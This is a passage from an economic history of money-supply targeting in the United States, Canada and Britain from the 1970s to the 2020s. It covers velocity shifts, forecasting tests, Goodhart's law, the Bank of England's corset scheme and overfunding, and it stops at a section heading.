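This repair held up better than Goldfeld's had for M1, but it would have been hard to use at the time. One version detected the main shift in velocity in 1992, another in 1993 and a third only in late 1994, so a forecaster in 1993 would not have known which to trust. A quicker way to find a new V\* is to run the model backwards and find the velocity that fits the inflation that has occurred. Hallman and Anderson (1993), in *Has the long-run velocity of M2 shifted?*, used an inverted P\* to test whether V\* was still constant. But Orphanides and Porter point out that a V\* chosen to cancel past forecast errors is circular and no help in forecasting.

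Economists disagreed about where the money had gone. The obvious explanation was that it had moved into bond and stock mutual funds, which had become much cheaper to buy. Ragan and Trehan report that M2, leaving out cash, fell from almost 27% of consumers' financial assets in 1989 to 17% in 1995, while the share in mutual funds grew about two and a half times, to 13.2%. But in those years the government was also closing or merging large numbers of failed thrifts (savings banks that mostly lend for housing). Duca, in *The case of the missing M2*, attributed most of the early shortfall to these closures and mergers, partly because they forced early repayment of some deposits. Lown, Peristiani and Robinson (1997), in *What was behind the M2 breakdown?*, found that M2's odd behaviour disappeared once they allowed for banks and thrifts that were short of capital.

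Velocity stayed high after the closures ended, though it should have fallen if they were the only cause. Duca (2000), in *Financial Technology Shocks and the Case of the Missing M2*, resolved the puzzle by allowing for changes in the cost of bond funds. Ragan and Trehan combine the two causes. Savers whose thrift closed could have kept their money in M2 by moving it to a healthy bank at a similar interest rate. Many moved it out of M2 instead, presumably because they saw little difference between a bank deposit and a fund. None of them was trying to get around the M2 target, so this was a change in circumstances rather than a case of Goodhart's law.

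### What money added to forecasts

P\* is only one way to use money in a forecast, and its failure might have been the fault of the model. Friedman and Kuttner (1996), in *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?*, asked a more general question: does money help to predict output or prices if the forecaster already knows the recent history of output, prices and interest rates? (This is the same Benjamin Friedman who had criticised money targets in 1977.)

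They asked the question 81 times, each time with a different sample. The first sample ran from 1960 to the end of 1974. They then moved the end date forward one quarter at a time until it reached the end of 1994. Once the sample was 20 years long, they also dropped the oldest quarter at each step. Each sample gives a rough idea of what an economist could have concluded at that date, although the figures had since been revised.

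They ran two tests on each sample. The first measured how much of the variation in output or prices two years ahead came from surprise movements in money. The second was stricter in one way, because it required recent money growth to improve a forecast of the next quarter's output growth or inflation by more than chance would explain.

| Money and what it predicts | Share of variation two years ahead | Improves the next-quarter forecast? |
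|---|---|---|
| M1 and prices | 14% at first, then rises quickly; negligible after the early 1980s | Yes in samples ending up to early 1983, never afterwards |
| M1 and output | 6% at first; jumps briefly in the early 1980s, then fades | Never |
| M2 and prices | Small throughout | Never |
| M2 and output | Larger, and passes a weak test in samples ending from 1977 to 1989 and again after 1991 | In one sample, ending in late 1975 |

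"Never" here means that the result was not significant even at the 10% level, a lenient standard that a useless indicator would pass one time in ten. M2 passed the second test in one of 162 cases (81 samples, two outcomes each). The samples overlap heavily, so the cases are far from independent, but a single pass is no evidence of a link.

So M2 had little record as a short-term predictor when the Federal Reserve turned to it. P\* was based instead on the idea that the *level* of prices follows the *level* of M2 over several years, and a test of quarterly growth rates can miss such a slow link. Friedman and Kuttner acknowledged this limitation but thought the evidence for the long-run link was weak.

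James Tobin, whose comments appeared with the paper, was puzzled by how much the results changed when a few quarters entered or left a 20-year sample. For example, M1's contribution to output spiked in the sample that ended in the second quarter of 1981 and dropped back a quarter later. An economist using these methods in 1981 could have reached quite different conclusions depending on the month. The loss of M1's link with prices is a more robust result, because it appears in both tests and lasts for more than a decade.

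### Four explanations, and why good control can hide a link

Friedman and Kuttner could rule out steadier money growth as the reason money had stopped predicting anything. M1 growth became much more variable in the 1980s, and the part of money's movement that their equations could not explain nearly doubled for both M1 and M2.

Another possibility is that the Federal Reserve had become good at keeping spending stable. Suppose 1% more money raises spending by 1%, and a boom in exports is about to raise spending by 2%. A central bank that sees this coming cuts money by 2%, and spending does not change. If it does this every time, an analyst who looks back at the data will see money vary while spending holds steady, and will conclude that money has no effect. A well-run heating system produces the same pattern, burning the most fuel on the coldest nights while the indoor temperature hardly changes.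 Now suppose the bank offsets only half of each change, which is sensible if it is unsure how strongly money affects spending. It cuts money by 1%, and spending rises by 1%. The analyst now sees less money alongside more spending, and gets the direction of the effect wrong.

An overseer therefore can't retire an indicator just because its correlation with the goal has disappeared. Friedman and Kuttner looked for evidence of the central bank's reactions. If the Federal Reserve was moving money to counter shocks to spending, those shocks should explain a growing share of the changes in money. To separate the kinds of shock, they borrowed assumptions from the economist Jordi Galí, for example that a shock to demand has no permanent effect on output. They found that spending shocks accounted for at most 17% of the variation in M1 growth, in 1980, and for almost none of it after the mid-1980s.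 The shares for M2 were also small after the early 1970s. If the Federal Reserve had been successfully stabilising the economy through money, these shares would have grown.

They favoured a third explanation, unstable money demand. They estimated that, from the mid-1980s, the typical size of shocks to M1 demand nearly doubled relative to that of shocks to spending. If the two kinds of shock are equally variable, Friedman's 1977 formula, with *b* = 1, implies that a central bank should attribute half of any money surprise to spending. If money-demand shocks then become twice as large relative to spending shocks, their relative variance quadruples, and the bank should attribute only a fifth. A 2% overshoot in money would then suggest 0.4% more spending instead of 1%.

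Tobin objected, with good reason, that the ratio had also been high in the early 1970s, when money demand was supposed to be stable, so the later rise only returned it to its earlier level. He thought the credit controls that President Carter imposed in 1980 caused that year's jump in spending shocks, which lowered the ratio. Part of the later rise also came from steadier spending, which raises the ratio even if money demand is no less stable than before. The case for unstable money demand is still strong, but it rests more on the forecast failures of the 1970s and the 1990s than on this ratio.

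The last explanation was that the Federal Reserve had lost its influence because so much lending now took place outside banks. Friedman and Kuttner found a little support for it. In the version of their model with M1, a one-point cut in the funds rate raised output two years later by about 0.8% until the early 1990s, and by slightly over 0.6% after that. But the decline came too late to explain why M1 had stopped predicting prices around 1983.

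### A target that remained on paper

Friedman and Kuttner also checked whether the Federal Reserve had been following its money targets. They estimated how the funds rate normally responded to inflation and unemployment, then looked for any extra response when money was off target. Between October 1979 and September 1982, the funds rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for every 1% that M1 was above the middle of its target range. In the other years of M1 targeting, the response was about 0.3 points, too small to tell apart from zero.

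The two authors found that the Federal Reserve clearly responded to M2 from mid-1980 to late 1986, but they could not detect a response after that. M2 became the main target at about the time the Federal Reserve seems to have stopped reacting to it. Tobin thought that money targeting had really ended even earlier, in 1982, and that the two authors had taken the official announcements too literally.

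Testifying to a House subcommittee on 20 July 1993, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly acknowledged that the historical relationships between money and income, and between money and prices, had "largely broken down" (House Banking Committee, *Report of the Federal Reserve Board*, 1993). He said that M2 had been "downgraded as a reliable indicator" and that no single variable had yet been found to replace it. In the meantime, he suggested paying attention to real interest rates, though he admitted that nobody can observe them directly. That difficulty had helped persuade central banks to turn from interest rates to money in the 1970s.

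At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman told Greenspan that Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, who usually disagreed, both thought policy was too tight. Milton Friedman had also accused the Federal Reserve of giving only lip service to its money targets. Greenspan said both men were wrong and that the argument depended on how to interpret the aggregates. Benjamin Friedman and Kuttner's estimates support Milton Friedman's narrower charge of lip service.

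In the same testimony Greenspan lowered the target ranges to 1 to 5% for M2 and 0 to 4% for the broader M3. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 required the Federal Reserve to set these ranges. He called the change purely technical and warned Congress not to read it as a tightening of policy. For the next seven years the Federal Reserve published ranges that it did not intend to follow. Friedman and Kuttner noticed that it took care not to call them targets in its reports and labelled them the "actual range" in its charts.

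The legal requirement to set ranges for money eventually expired, and the Federal Reserve noted in a footnote to its July 2000 report that its policy committee had therefore set none that June. The delay probably did little harm, since by then few people took the ranges seriously. But by writing an intermediate target into law, Congress had left the central bank to choose between following a broken indicator and quietly ignoring an instruction from the body it answers to. Friedman and Kuttner advised legislators to set the final goals and let the central bank choose how to pursue them.

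### The money surge of 2020 and 2021

M2 grew by about a quarter in 2020, faster than in any year since the series began in 1959, and US inflation reached about 9% in mid-2022. Many economists had ignored the surge in M2 because they regarded money demand as unstable.

Bordo, Duca and Jones argue in a Hoover Institution working paper that money growth deserved attention. They use a Divisia aggregate, which gives more weight to money that is more useful for payments, so a dollar of cash counts for more than a dollar of savings. They put it into a P\* model that lets long-run velocity change, and add an index of global supply chain pressure. They conclude that the inflation came mostly from demand, which Divisia money had tracked, and less from supply problems. They also note that prices did not return to their old path when supply chains recovered.

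That last observation is weak evidence. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and does not try to reverse earlier price rises, so a temporary shortage can also leave prices permanently higher. People who blame supply more can point to the shortages and high energy prices of the time. A simple correlation between money and inflation cannot show how much money and supply each contributed.

The *Money Still Matters* report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, traces economists' neglect of money to two 1992 papers, one by Friedman and Kuttner and the other by Ben Bernanke and Alan Blinder. Bernanke and Blinder found that money added little to a forecast that already included the federal funds rate. Their finding may not have applied in 2020, when the funds rate was close to zero. Because the rate could not fall much further, it gave little information about how loose policy was, and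 money could have provided some.

Some of the good fit of the Divisia version of P\* may be luck, however, because economists chose it knowing how the original had failed. It also needs the same repairs as M2 did. *Money growth and inflation in the euro area, UK, and USA*, which tests P\* with Divisia money, notes that the long-run velocity of these aggregates has shifted in the United States too. M2 itself shrank from late 2022 into 2023 while prices kept rising. This is consistent with P\*, which depends on the level of M2, and that level was still high. But a forecaster who looked only at M2's growth would have expected something close to deflation.

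M2 had also given false alarms. In the early 1990s it pointed to deflation that never came. In the last quarter of 2003 it shrank at the fastest rate since 1959, but Bernanke found no evident effect on prices or spending. Later data revisions removed part of the fall, but much of it remained unexplained. A policymaker who followed M2 would have cut interest rates both times for no good reason. Checking other evidence more closely after each extreme reading would have wasted a few days' work on the false alarms and might have given an early warning in 2020. In 2006 Bernanke thought it unwise to rely heavily on money but sensible to keep watching it, and the inflation of 2021 and 2022 is the best argument so far for continuing to watch it.

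## Canada: a target adopted with a written warning, 1975 to 1982

The Bank of Canada announced its first target for M1 in November 1975. Within four months, its Governor, Gerald Bouey, explained in the annual report for 1975 how the target might fail. He wrote that M1 would be useful only while people held a reasonably predictable amount of it per dollar of income. He thought their habits might change, "perhaps in response to innovations in payments technology" and in the accounts that banks and their competitors offered, and he promised that the Bank would watch for such changes. Bouey (1982) repeated the passage in *Statement prepared for the appearance of Gerald K. Bouey*, which he delivered to a Senate committee in December 1982, a few days after he had withdrawn the target.

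Both developments he named took place, but he had given no figure for how large a change would be too large, and no procedure for dropping the target if such a change occurred.

### Why the Bank wanted a target

Inflation had taken the Bank by surprise in the early 1970s. Its economists later found that M1, which in Canada meant cash and demand deposits at the chartered banks, had sped up well before prices did. Economic forecasts had been much less help. A money target also promised some protection from political pressure. In *Monetary Policy*, a lecture to fellow central bankers, Bouey (1982) said he had always found it easier to convince people that policy should have been tighter in the past than that it should be tight now.

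The timing had a more practical reason. John Crow, who worked at the Bank and succeeded Bouey in 1987, recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2013) that senior staff had been pressing for a target. The Bank also needed something with falling numbers to accompany the price and wage controls the government was about to introduce. Crow compares this to filling a shop window. The first range was at least 10% but less than 15% a year (Bank of Canada, *Annual report of the Governor to the Minister of Finance*, 1976), and the Bank intended to lower it gradually. Wage contracts already assumed more inflation, so Bouey expected a sudden cut to cause widespread bankruptcies and soaring unemployment, and he rejected the idea.

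The Bank used M1 to help it choose short-term interest rates, but its staff still did all the analysis they would have done without a target. Bouey told the senators that the Bank had never treated the target as an "automatic pilot". One reason was that M1 reacted slowly to falls in the Canadian dollar. A weaker dollar raised import prices, and people needed more money only after the higher prices had spread through the economy. The Bank therefore often raised interest rates as soon as the dollar fell, even if this temporarily pushed M1 below its target range.

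The Bank also avoided most of the base drift that troubled the Federal Reserve. Charles Freedman, a deputy governor of the Bank, explains in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century* that it had no fixed date for starting a new range. It waited until M1 was near the middle of the old one, which happened about every thirteen months, so there was little or no miss to carry forward. Freedman finds it surprising that the Bank never explained this to the public. The Bank did start from a different point when it judged that new banking services had changed the demand for M1. According to its *Annual Report 1982*, it had to allow for such changes after 1976–77 and again after 1980.

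### Inflation rises while M1 slows

Inflation excluding food and energy fell at first, from about 9% in late 1975 to about 5½% in mid-1978, though price and wage controls make it hard to know how much the target contributed. It then climbed to about 8% by mid-1979, even though M1 growth was still slowing. At the time, people mostly blamed the end of the controls and higher oil prices. Freedman (2005), in *Reflections on October 6, 1979, and Its Aftermath*, puts much of the blame on M1 itself, because demand for M1 was very sensitive to interest rates.

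Suppose inflation rises from 6% to 8%. After a year, prices are about 2% higher than the Bank planned, so people want about 2% more M1. If each one-point rise in interest rates makes them want 2% less, the Bank can bring M1 back to target by raising rates by one point. But inflation has risen by two points, so the real cost of borrowing has fallen, and people have more reason to borrow and spend than before even though the Bank has hit its target.

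To stop the inflation sooner, the Bank would have had to raise rates further and push M1 below its target, which would have been hard to explain. Benjamin Friedman's 1977 analysis had already shown that a money target makes the best use of the figures only if money demand does not respond to interest rates. Bouey had warned that the relationship between M1 and spending might change, but this problem existed even when the relationship held. Freedman adds that the Bank may have allowed too little for new banking services when it set its later ranges, so part of the trouble may have been the kind Bouey expected.

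### How the money left M1

The first of the two innovations was for businesses, and it resembled the cash management that large American firms had taken up in the 1970s. Banks began to add up all of a company's accounts across the country at the end of each day, so that a surplus in Halifax could cover a shortfall in Vancouver and the company could hold less money. Sometimes the bank also moved any surplus into an interest-paying account overnight, or used it to pay down the company's loan. Some companies ended up with no balance that counted in M1, although they were paying their bills as before. Others left their money in M1 accounts but negotiated interest on it, or lower bank charges.

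Banks also introduced new accounts for individuals. Savings accounts had paid interest on the lowest balance of the month, so someone who moved spare money into one for two weeks might earn nothing on it. From late 1979 banks offered accounts that paid interest on each day's balance, which made even a short transfer worthwhile. They then added accounts that combined cheque-writing with a market rate of interest, as long as the balance stayed above a minimum. Many people no longer needed a separate chequing account, and M1 fell as they closed theirs.

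Freedman puts the resulting fall in demand for M1 in the early 1980s at about 15%. If people need 15% less M1 for the same spending, a given amount of M1 can support about 18% more spending (1 ÷ 0.85). If the Bank had ignored the shift and encouraged M1 to grow back to its old path, it would have fed a spending boom. By mid-1981 consumer prices were already rising by more than 12% a year.

American economists often blamed deregulation for this kind of trouble. Canada helps test that explanation because it had removed its controls on bank interest rates more than a decade earlier. Bouey instead blamed inflation, high interest rates and cheaper computing. The Bank contributed indirectly by raising interest rates to fight inflation, which made the new accounts more attractive, but, as in the United States, people were not reacting to the M1 target itself.

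### More than a year of disuse

Bouey told the senators on 8 December 1982 that the Bank had known for more than a year that M1 was giving poor signals and had not followed it. The Bank must have stopped using the target by early December 1981. In the annual report that went to the finance minister in February 1982, Bouey wrote that he was "not inclined to draw inferences" from recent M1 growth unless other indicators confirmed them. In his lecture that September, he described the Bank's use of the target as "considerably qualified". He withdrew the target on 29 November in a speech to the Canadian Club in Toronto. The speech, *Recovering from Inflation* (Bouey 1982), was mostly about inflation, and he asked the audience to bear with him while he explained "this rather technical matter".

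He told the senators that the Bank had delayed because it hoped to repair the target. It had done so before, and it saw two ways to try again. The first was to lower the target range to allow for the money that had left M1, but the Bank needed to know how much had left. Bouey had said in September that reliable estimates came only after a considerable time, and a revision of the banking law had temporarily disrupted the figures banks reported. The new services were also still spreading, so even a good estimate would soon have been out of date.

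The other possibility was a broader definition of money. Staff tried M1A, which added the interest-paying accounts that most of the missing money seemed to have moved into. M1A still left out some of that money, and it included a good deal of ordinary savings that people kept in the same accounts. It also could not correct for companies that now needed less money, because that money had not moved to another account. The Bank decided it was too early to use M1A as a target.

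Bouey may have had another reason to wait, though he did not give it. He believed that without money targets, central banks would have taken longer to raise interest rates as far as they needed to, or would never have done so. In the summer of 1981, Canadian short-term rates were above 20%. If he had dropped the target then, many people might have concluded that the Bank was giving up on reducing inflation.

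But the Bank had also offered the target as a standard for the public to judge its performance. From mid-1981 into early 1982, M1 understated how fast money was growing. Anyone who took the published range seriously would have thought policy was tighter than it was, during a recession in which unemployment rose from 7% to over 12%. People who read Bouey's reports closely knew to discount M1. Others did not, and some of them thought he was changing policy when he announced that the Bank was withdrawing the target. The harm was probably modest, since Crow recalls that people outside the Bank were increasingly ignoring the targets too.

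It was reasonable for the Bank to try to repair M1, but it did not need to keep the target in force while it tried. It kept looking for a usable aggregate after it dropped the target in November 1982, and it could have suspended the target a year earlier and done the same. Volcker had suspended the American M1 target in October 1982 without a replacement ready. Bouey's hints were accurate, but he did not tell the public plainly until November that the Bank had stopped following M1.

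### "M1 abandoned us"

Bouey made the best-known remark about the end of money targets, "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us." Some people credit it to Crow, but Crow himself credits Bouey. *Can a Bank Change?*, a 2000 lecture by Gordon Thiessen, then Governor of the Bank of Canada, traces it to page 12 of the minutes of a House of Commons committee for 28 March 1983, when Bouey was Governor. The confusion may come partly from loose dating. For example, Robson and Kronick's *Money Growth in Canada is Ominously Weak* names Bouey but describes him as Governor in the late 1980s, when Crow held the job for most of that period.

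The remark fairly describes what the new accounts did, but it makes M1 sound like a good guide until then. Inflation had started to rise again in 1978, several years before the Bank stopped following M1.

### Eight years without a target

The Bank tested other monetary aggregates and found none stable enough to replace M1. For a time its staff used total spending, not adjusted for inflation, to guide their internal forecasts. The Bank did not make this a public target, partly because people might have thought it was trying to control their incomes.

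The Bank still used money as an information variable. If the aggregates were growing quickly while the staff forecast low inflation, the staff looked for a new banking service that could explain the growth. If they could not find one, they had to reconsider the forecast. This is roughly what Bouey had promised in early 1976, except that the Bank no longer had a published target to defend.

Inflation stayed between about 3 and 5% for most of the 1980s, so the Bank managed tolerably well without a target. It mostly had trouble explaining its policy. Thiessen describes how a rise in US interest rates could lower the Canadian dollar and push up import prices. Because nobody knew how much inflation the Bank would accept, people expected other prices to follow, and investors demanded higher interest rates to protect themselves. If the Bank tried to keep rates low, investors took this as a sign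 that it would tolerate inflation, and rates could rise even more. The Bank often had to follow US rates up even when conditions in Canada did not justify it.

In January 1988 Crow announced that the Bank's main aim was price stability, but he did not say what inflation rate that meant or when the Bank would reach it. The Bank and the government announced targets for inflation itself in February 1991. A new sales tax had just raised prices, and the government wanted to persuade workers not to expect further increases.

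### The monetary conditions index

Without M1, the Bank paid more attention to the exchange rate, and it eventually combined the exchange rate with interest rates in a monetary conditions index. New Zealand's central bank also used an index of this kind in the late 1990s. The idea was sensible for a small economy that trades a lot. Higher interest rates discourage borrowing, and a stronger currency makes exports dearer and imports cheaper, so both reduce spending on the country's own goods. In its simplest form the index is

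change in index = change in interest rate + *w* × percentage change in the currency's value

where *w* is how much a 1% rise in the currency slows the economy, compared with a one-point rise in interest rates. Suppose *w* is one third. If the dollar falls by 3%, the index falls by one point, and the central bank can restore it by raising interest rates by one point.

Whether it should do so depends on why the dollar fell, but the index falls by one point whatever the cause. If investors have decided to hold fewer Canadian assets, Canadian exports become cheaper and the economy gets a boost it did not need. Raising rates by a point offsets that boost. But if the dollar fell because the world price of Canadian metals dropped, exporters are already losing income and the weaker dollar makes up for part of the loss. Raising rates would then make the slump worse.

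Freedman reports that the Bank understood this, but that financial markets tended to treat every fall in the dollar as the first kind and expected the Bank to raise interest rates each time. The Bank's problem with M1 had been that depositors changed their behaviour, whereas the problem with the index was that traders used it to predict the Bank's next move. It was a poor guide to that, though it could still give a reasonable measure of how interest rates and the dollar were affecting spending.

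In 1998 the Bank stopped using the index as an input to its decisions because it had not convinced markets that the cause of an exchange-rate movement mattered. Its staff still had to work out the cause of each movement in the dollar, as they had before the index existed.

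## Britain: the sterling M3 target, 1976 to 1987

Britain published its first money target in July 1976. By then the equations linking money to spending had been failing for almost five years, and Goodhart had already stated his law. The measure was therefore unreliable before the government targeted it, although people often say that targeting ruined it.

### The 1971 reform

During the 1960s the government limited how much banks could lend, and the big high-street banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay on deposits. Economists at the Bank of England used data from those years to estimate money-demand equations much like Goldfeld's. The Bank concluded from the results that it could control money with interest rates alone. In September 1971 the authorities abolished the lending limits and the banks gave up their agreement, in a reform called Competition and Credit Control.

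Banks then began to compete for large deposits from companies. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested the old equations on the next ten quarters using static forecasts, which are an easier test. M3 covers cash and all the deposits of British residents at British banks. Its equation still predicted too little money in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice its usual size. M3 grew by about 75% between the third quarter of 1971 and early 1974, and companies roughly doubled their holdings of it. M1 grew by about 20%, and its equation missed badly only twice.

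Some of the growth in M3 came from "round tripping". Banks were slow to change their overdraft rates, so when market interest rates jumped, a large company could borrow from its bank, deposit the money at a higher rate and keep the difference. This raised both lending and M3 without any spending.

Meanwhile the Bank had started to use the equation, as Needham (2014) describes from government archives in *The 1981 Budget*. In March 1972 the government wanted the economy to grow by 5%, and the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by about 20% to allow this without higher interest rates. The Bank and the Treasury, the finance ministry, turned the forecast into an unpublished target. They hoped that growth above 20% would oblige the prime minister, Edward Heath, to accept a rise in rates. M3 grew by 27% that year, and the government told the Bank to find a way to control it without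 higher rates.

This was the experience behind Goodhart's 1975 paper. He almost certainly had M3 in mind, though his later account, *Goodhart's law*, doesn't name the British aggregate. M3 was the aggregate the authorities had tried to control, and Needham also connects the law to this episode. Goodhart could not have meant the target for sterling M3 (£M3), which excludes foreign-currency deposits, because the government adopted that target only in December 1976.

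As in the United States after 1979, the Lucas critique fits the breakdown better than Goodhart's law. The equations described how people held money while the lending limits were in force, and the authorities abolished those limits partly because the equations looked reliable. The unpublished target didn't cause the breakdown, since the errors Hacche reported begin in the last quarter of 1971, before the target existed. The banks weren't evading anything when they bid for deposits, because the reform was meant to make them compete.

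### A target without an equation

The Bank's economists knew that the equation for broad money had failed. According to Needham, Goodhart wrote around the start of 1977 that the statistical basis for monetarism had "recently largely collapsed", but that this was perhaps not the best time to draw much attention to it. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) quotes an internal note from September 1977 that there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3.

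The government adopted a target anyway, partly to calm investors. In 1976 the pound was falling and the government was struggling to sell its bonds. Davies (2012) argues in *The Evolution of British Monetarism* that investors had started to watch the money supply because they thought the authorities and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were watching it. It didn't much matter to them whether the theory was right. Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), later wrote that he published the targets largely to placate the markets. He announced 12% growth for M3 in July 1976 and a range of 9 to 13% for sterling M3 that December, when Britain was borrowing from the IMF.

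The other reason was government borrowing. Broad money is tied to it by an accounting identity:

growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending in sterling + net inflows from abroad

Leaving aside a few smaller items, if the government borrows £10 billion and sells £7 billion of bonds to pension funds and other investors outside the banks, the remaining £3 billion adds to £M3. A Chancellor who has promised to limit £M3 must borrow less, sell more bonds or discourage bank lending, and the last two usually mean higher interest rates. Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, hoped a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck".

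M1 had no such accounting link to government borrowing, as the Bank official John Fforde explains in *Setting monetary objectives*, a 1982 paper. The equation for M1 also still worked, and in November 1977 the Bank proposed a target for M1 alongside the one for £M3. A Treasury official objected that the Governor liked M1 mainly because it would give the Bank more say over interest rates. The Treasury rejected the proposal and kept £M3, which predicted less well, partly to keep its own power over interest rates.

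The target did sometimes change government policy. In 1977 the Bank was selling pounds to stop the currency from rising, and these sales added to £M3. Healey had to choose between the exchange rate and the target, and he let the pound rise. In the summer of 1978, when investors again stopped buying bonds, he raised employers' national insurance contributions and brought back a control on bank deposits. But the IMF had set its own limits on borrowing and credit, so it is hard to say how much the money target achieved alone. Hotson thinks the return to monetary discipline depended on the IMF.

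### The corset

The control Healey brought back was the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. His Conservative predecessors had introduced it in December 1973 to slow M3 without raising interest rates further. It was in force three times, the last from June 1978 to June 1980. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) reviews how it worked.

The Bank of England limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. In the last period, the limit was 4% in the first few months and 1% a month after that. A bank that exceeded the limit had to leave part of the excess with the Bank without interest. The share was 5% on the first three percentage points of excess, 25% on the next two and 50% on anything beyond.

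At an interest rate of 17%, the top penalty made new lending unprofitable. A bank that took in another £100 paid the depositor £17 a year but had to leave £50 idle, so it could lend only £50 and had to charge 34% to cover the interest. In the lowest penalty band, it could lend £95 and break even at about 18%.

Banks found other ways to arrange the same loans. Suppose a company wants to borrow £1 million for three months, and an investor has £1 million to deposit. Normally the investor puts the money in the bank and the bank lends it to the company, so £M3 rises by £1 million. Under the corset they could do this instead:

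1. The company writes a bill, a promise to pay £1 million in three months.
2. The bank guarantees the bill for a fee.
3. The investor buys the bill from the company.

The company gets its money, and the investor holds something about as safe and as easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank has neither made a loan nor taken a deposit, so £M3 doesn't change.

The Bank of England could see this happening. Bank-guaranteed bills held outside the banks, known as the "bill leak", rose from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. City analysts added them back to get an "adjusted" £M3, and the Bank published the figures from September 1979. The Bank could have brought the bills under the corset, but it thought companies would then lend to each other directly, which would have been harder to measure.

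Banks gained a second way around the corset in October 1979, when the new Conservative government abolished exchange controls. A bank could now book both the deposit and the loan at a branch in Paris, where the corset did not apply. The Governor asked British banks not to do this, but his request could not cover foreign banks.

Banks also prepared for the corset when it was off. They expected it to return, and each bank's limit would depend on its deposits at the start, so they had a reason to build deposits up. Between July 1977 and June 1978, interest-bearing deposits grew by 21% while £M3 grew by 14%. The Bank of England responded by backdating the starting point to before the announcement.

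The bill leak is a much better example of Goodhart's law than the breakdown of 1971, although the banks were avoiding a limit on their deposits and cared little about the £M3 target itself. In the first half of 1980, when the leak was near its peak, recorded £M3 grew at an annual rate of 11.2%, just above the target range of 7 to 11%.

The government had announced in March that the corset would end in June. £M3 grew by about 5% in July alone and by more than 7% over three months. The Bank had expected a rise of about 3%. In Hansard (1980), the record of debates in Parliament, the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson guessed that returning business explained 4 to 6 percentage points of an 8% rise in July and August. In July the bill leak shrank by £1,000 million while private deposits rose by £3,000 million, so bills could account for at most a third of that month's increase. Money coming back from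 abroad might have explained some of the rest, but the Bank found little sign of it when the figures arrived.

In Hansard (1981) the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, says that all the corset had achieved was to make the published figures "artificially low". The Bank's review is more favourable, saying that the corset reduced round tripping and made banks bid less aggressively for large deposits, and that it may have helped to sell government bonds. But by 1980 the corset had made it impossible to tell how fast money was really growing, just as the government was relying on the figures more than ever.

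### The 1980 strategy and interest rates of 17%

The Conservatives won the election of May 1979 with a promise to control inflation through the money supply. On Howe's first day as Chancellor, Treasury officials warned him that nobody had found a relationship between M3 and incomes that stayed stable during the 1970s. In June he cut the £M3 target from 8–12% to 7–11% and raised the Bank's lending rate from 12% to 14%. In October £M3 growth rose above the target range, and investors stopped buying government bonds because they expected rates to go higher. In November the authorities raised the rate to 17%, the highest in British history.

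In March 1980 Howe published the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set target ranges for £M3 growth over the next four years, falling from 7–11% in 1980/81 to 4–8% in 1983/84. Lawson, its main designer, wanted the strategy to work through expectations. If unions and companies believed that money would grow more slowly, they would settle for smaller rises in pay and prices, and inflation could fall with fewer job losses. But they would have little reason to believe it unless the government hit its targets.

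The Governor, Gordon Richardson, told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that it was hard enough to set a target for one year. Two economists had sent Goodhart a similar proposal a few months earlier, and he drafted a letter calling their way of picking numbers "breath-taking in its irresponsibility". But Fforde mentions some statistical support for the strategy, from new research that allowed for the 1971 reform and seemed to show that controlling £M3 would reliably bring inflation down.

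Higher interest rates turned out to be a poor way to slow £M3. Most of it earned interest, so when rates went up, deposits paid more and people had little reason to move their money elsewhere. Companies were slow to cut their borrowing, and some borrowed more at first to pay the higher interest or to finance unsold goods. A rate rise might eventually lower £M3, but its first effect could be to increase it.

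The economy was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Output fell by 5.9% and manufacturing output by 15%. The pound had risen sharply, partly because of North Sea oil, and exporters were struggling. In July 1980, less than four months after the strategy began, the authorities cut the lending rate to 16% even though £M3 was above its range. Hotson heard that Richardson had compared £M3 to a garden thermometer, which you would assume was broken if it showed warm weather when you could see frost on the ground.

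The rate fell to 14% in November and 12% in March 1981. By then £M3 was eight percentage points over its target for the year, and Howe made no serious attempt to reverse the excess. Inflation had peaked at 22% in May 1980, and it fell to 13% by January 1981 and below 10% in 1982. Richardson's thermometer reading was right, and continuing to raise rates until £M3 came back into range would have made a deep recession worse.

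### Overfunding

With the corset gone and interest rates working badly, the authorities turned to sales of government debt, the part of the identity they could control most directly. They began overfunding, which meant selling more bonds than the government needed to cover its borrowing, so that £M3 would grow more slowly than bank lending.

Suppose the government borrows £10 billion, banks lend £9 billion, and no money flows in from abroad. If the government sells £10 billion of bonds to investors other than banks, £M3 grows by £9 billion. If it sells £12 billion instead, £M3 grows by £7 billion, because investors pay for the extra £2 billion out of their bank deposits.

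That payment also took £2 billion of cash out of the banks and into the government's account at the Bank of England. If the Bank had done nothing, the banks would have competed for cash and short-term interest rates would have risen sharply. So it bought £2 billion of commercial bills from them, which are companies' promises to pay, like the ones in the bill leak. This gave the banks their cash back, while £M3 stayed £2 billion lower.

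Companies still owed the same amount, but they now owed £2 billion of it to the Bank of England. In effect, the public sector had borrowed long-term from pension funds to lend to companies for a few months. This had some real effect, because investors now held bonds instead of deposits they could spend at once, and the extra bond sales raised long-term interest rates slightly. But it did very little to restrain the bank lending that was pushing up £M3.

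The Bank's large purchases of bills may even have added to sterling M3. They tended to hold down the interest rate on bills, so companies could issue bills and deposit the money at a slightly higher rate, which was round tripping again. Hotson recalls that his group at the Bank spent an immense amount of time trying to work out how much of this was happening.

In his 1987 lecture *The instruments of monetary policy*, the next Governor of the Bank of England, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, explained why the policy ended in 1985. It had created very large cash shortages in the money market, and some commentators thought it gave only the appearance of monetary control. Much of the growth in £M3 also seemed to come from changes in banking that did not threaten higher inflation, so there was less reason to restrain it.

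### How the target ended

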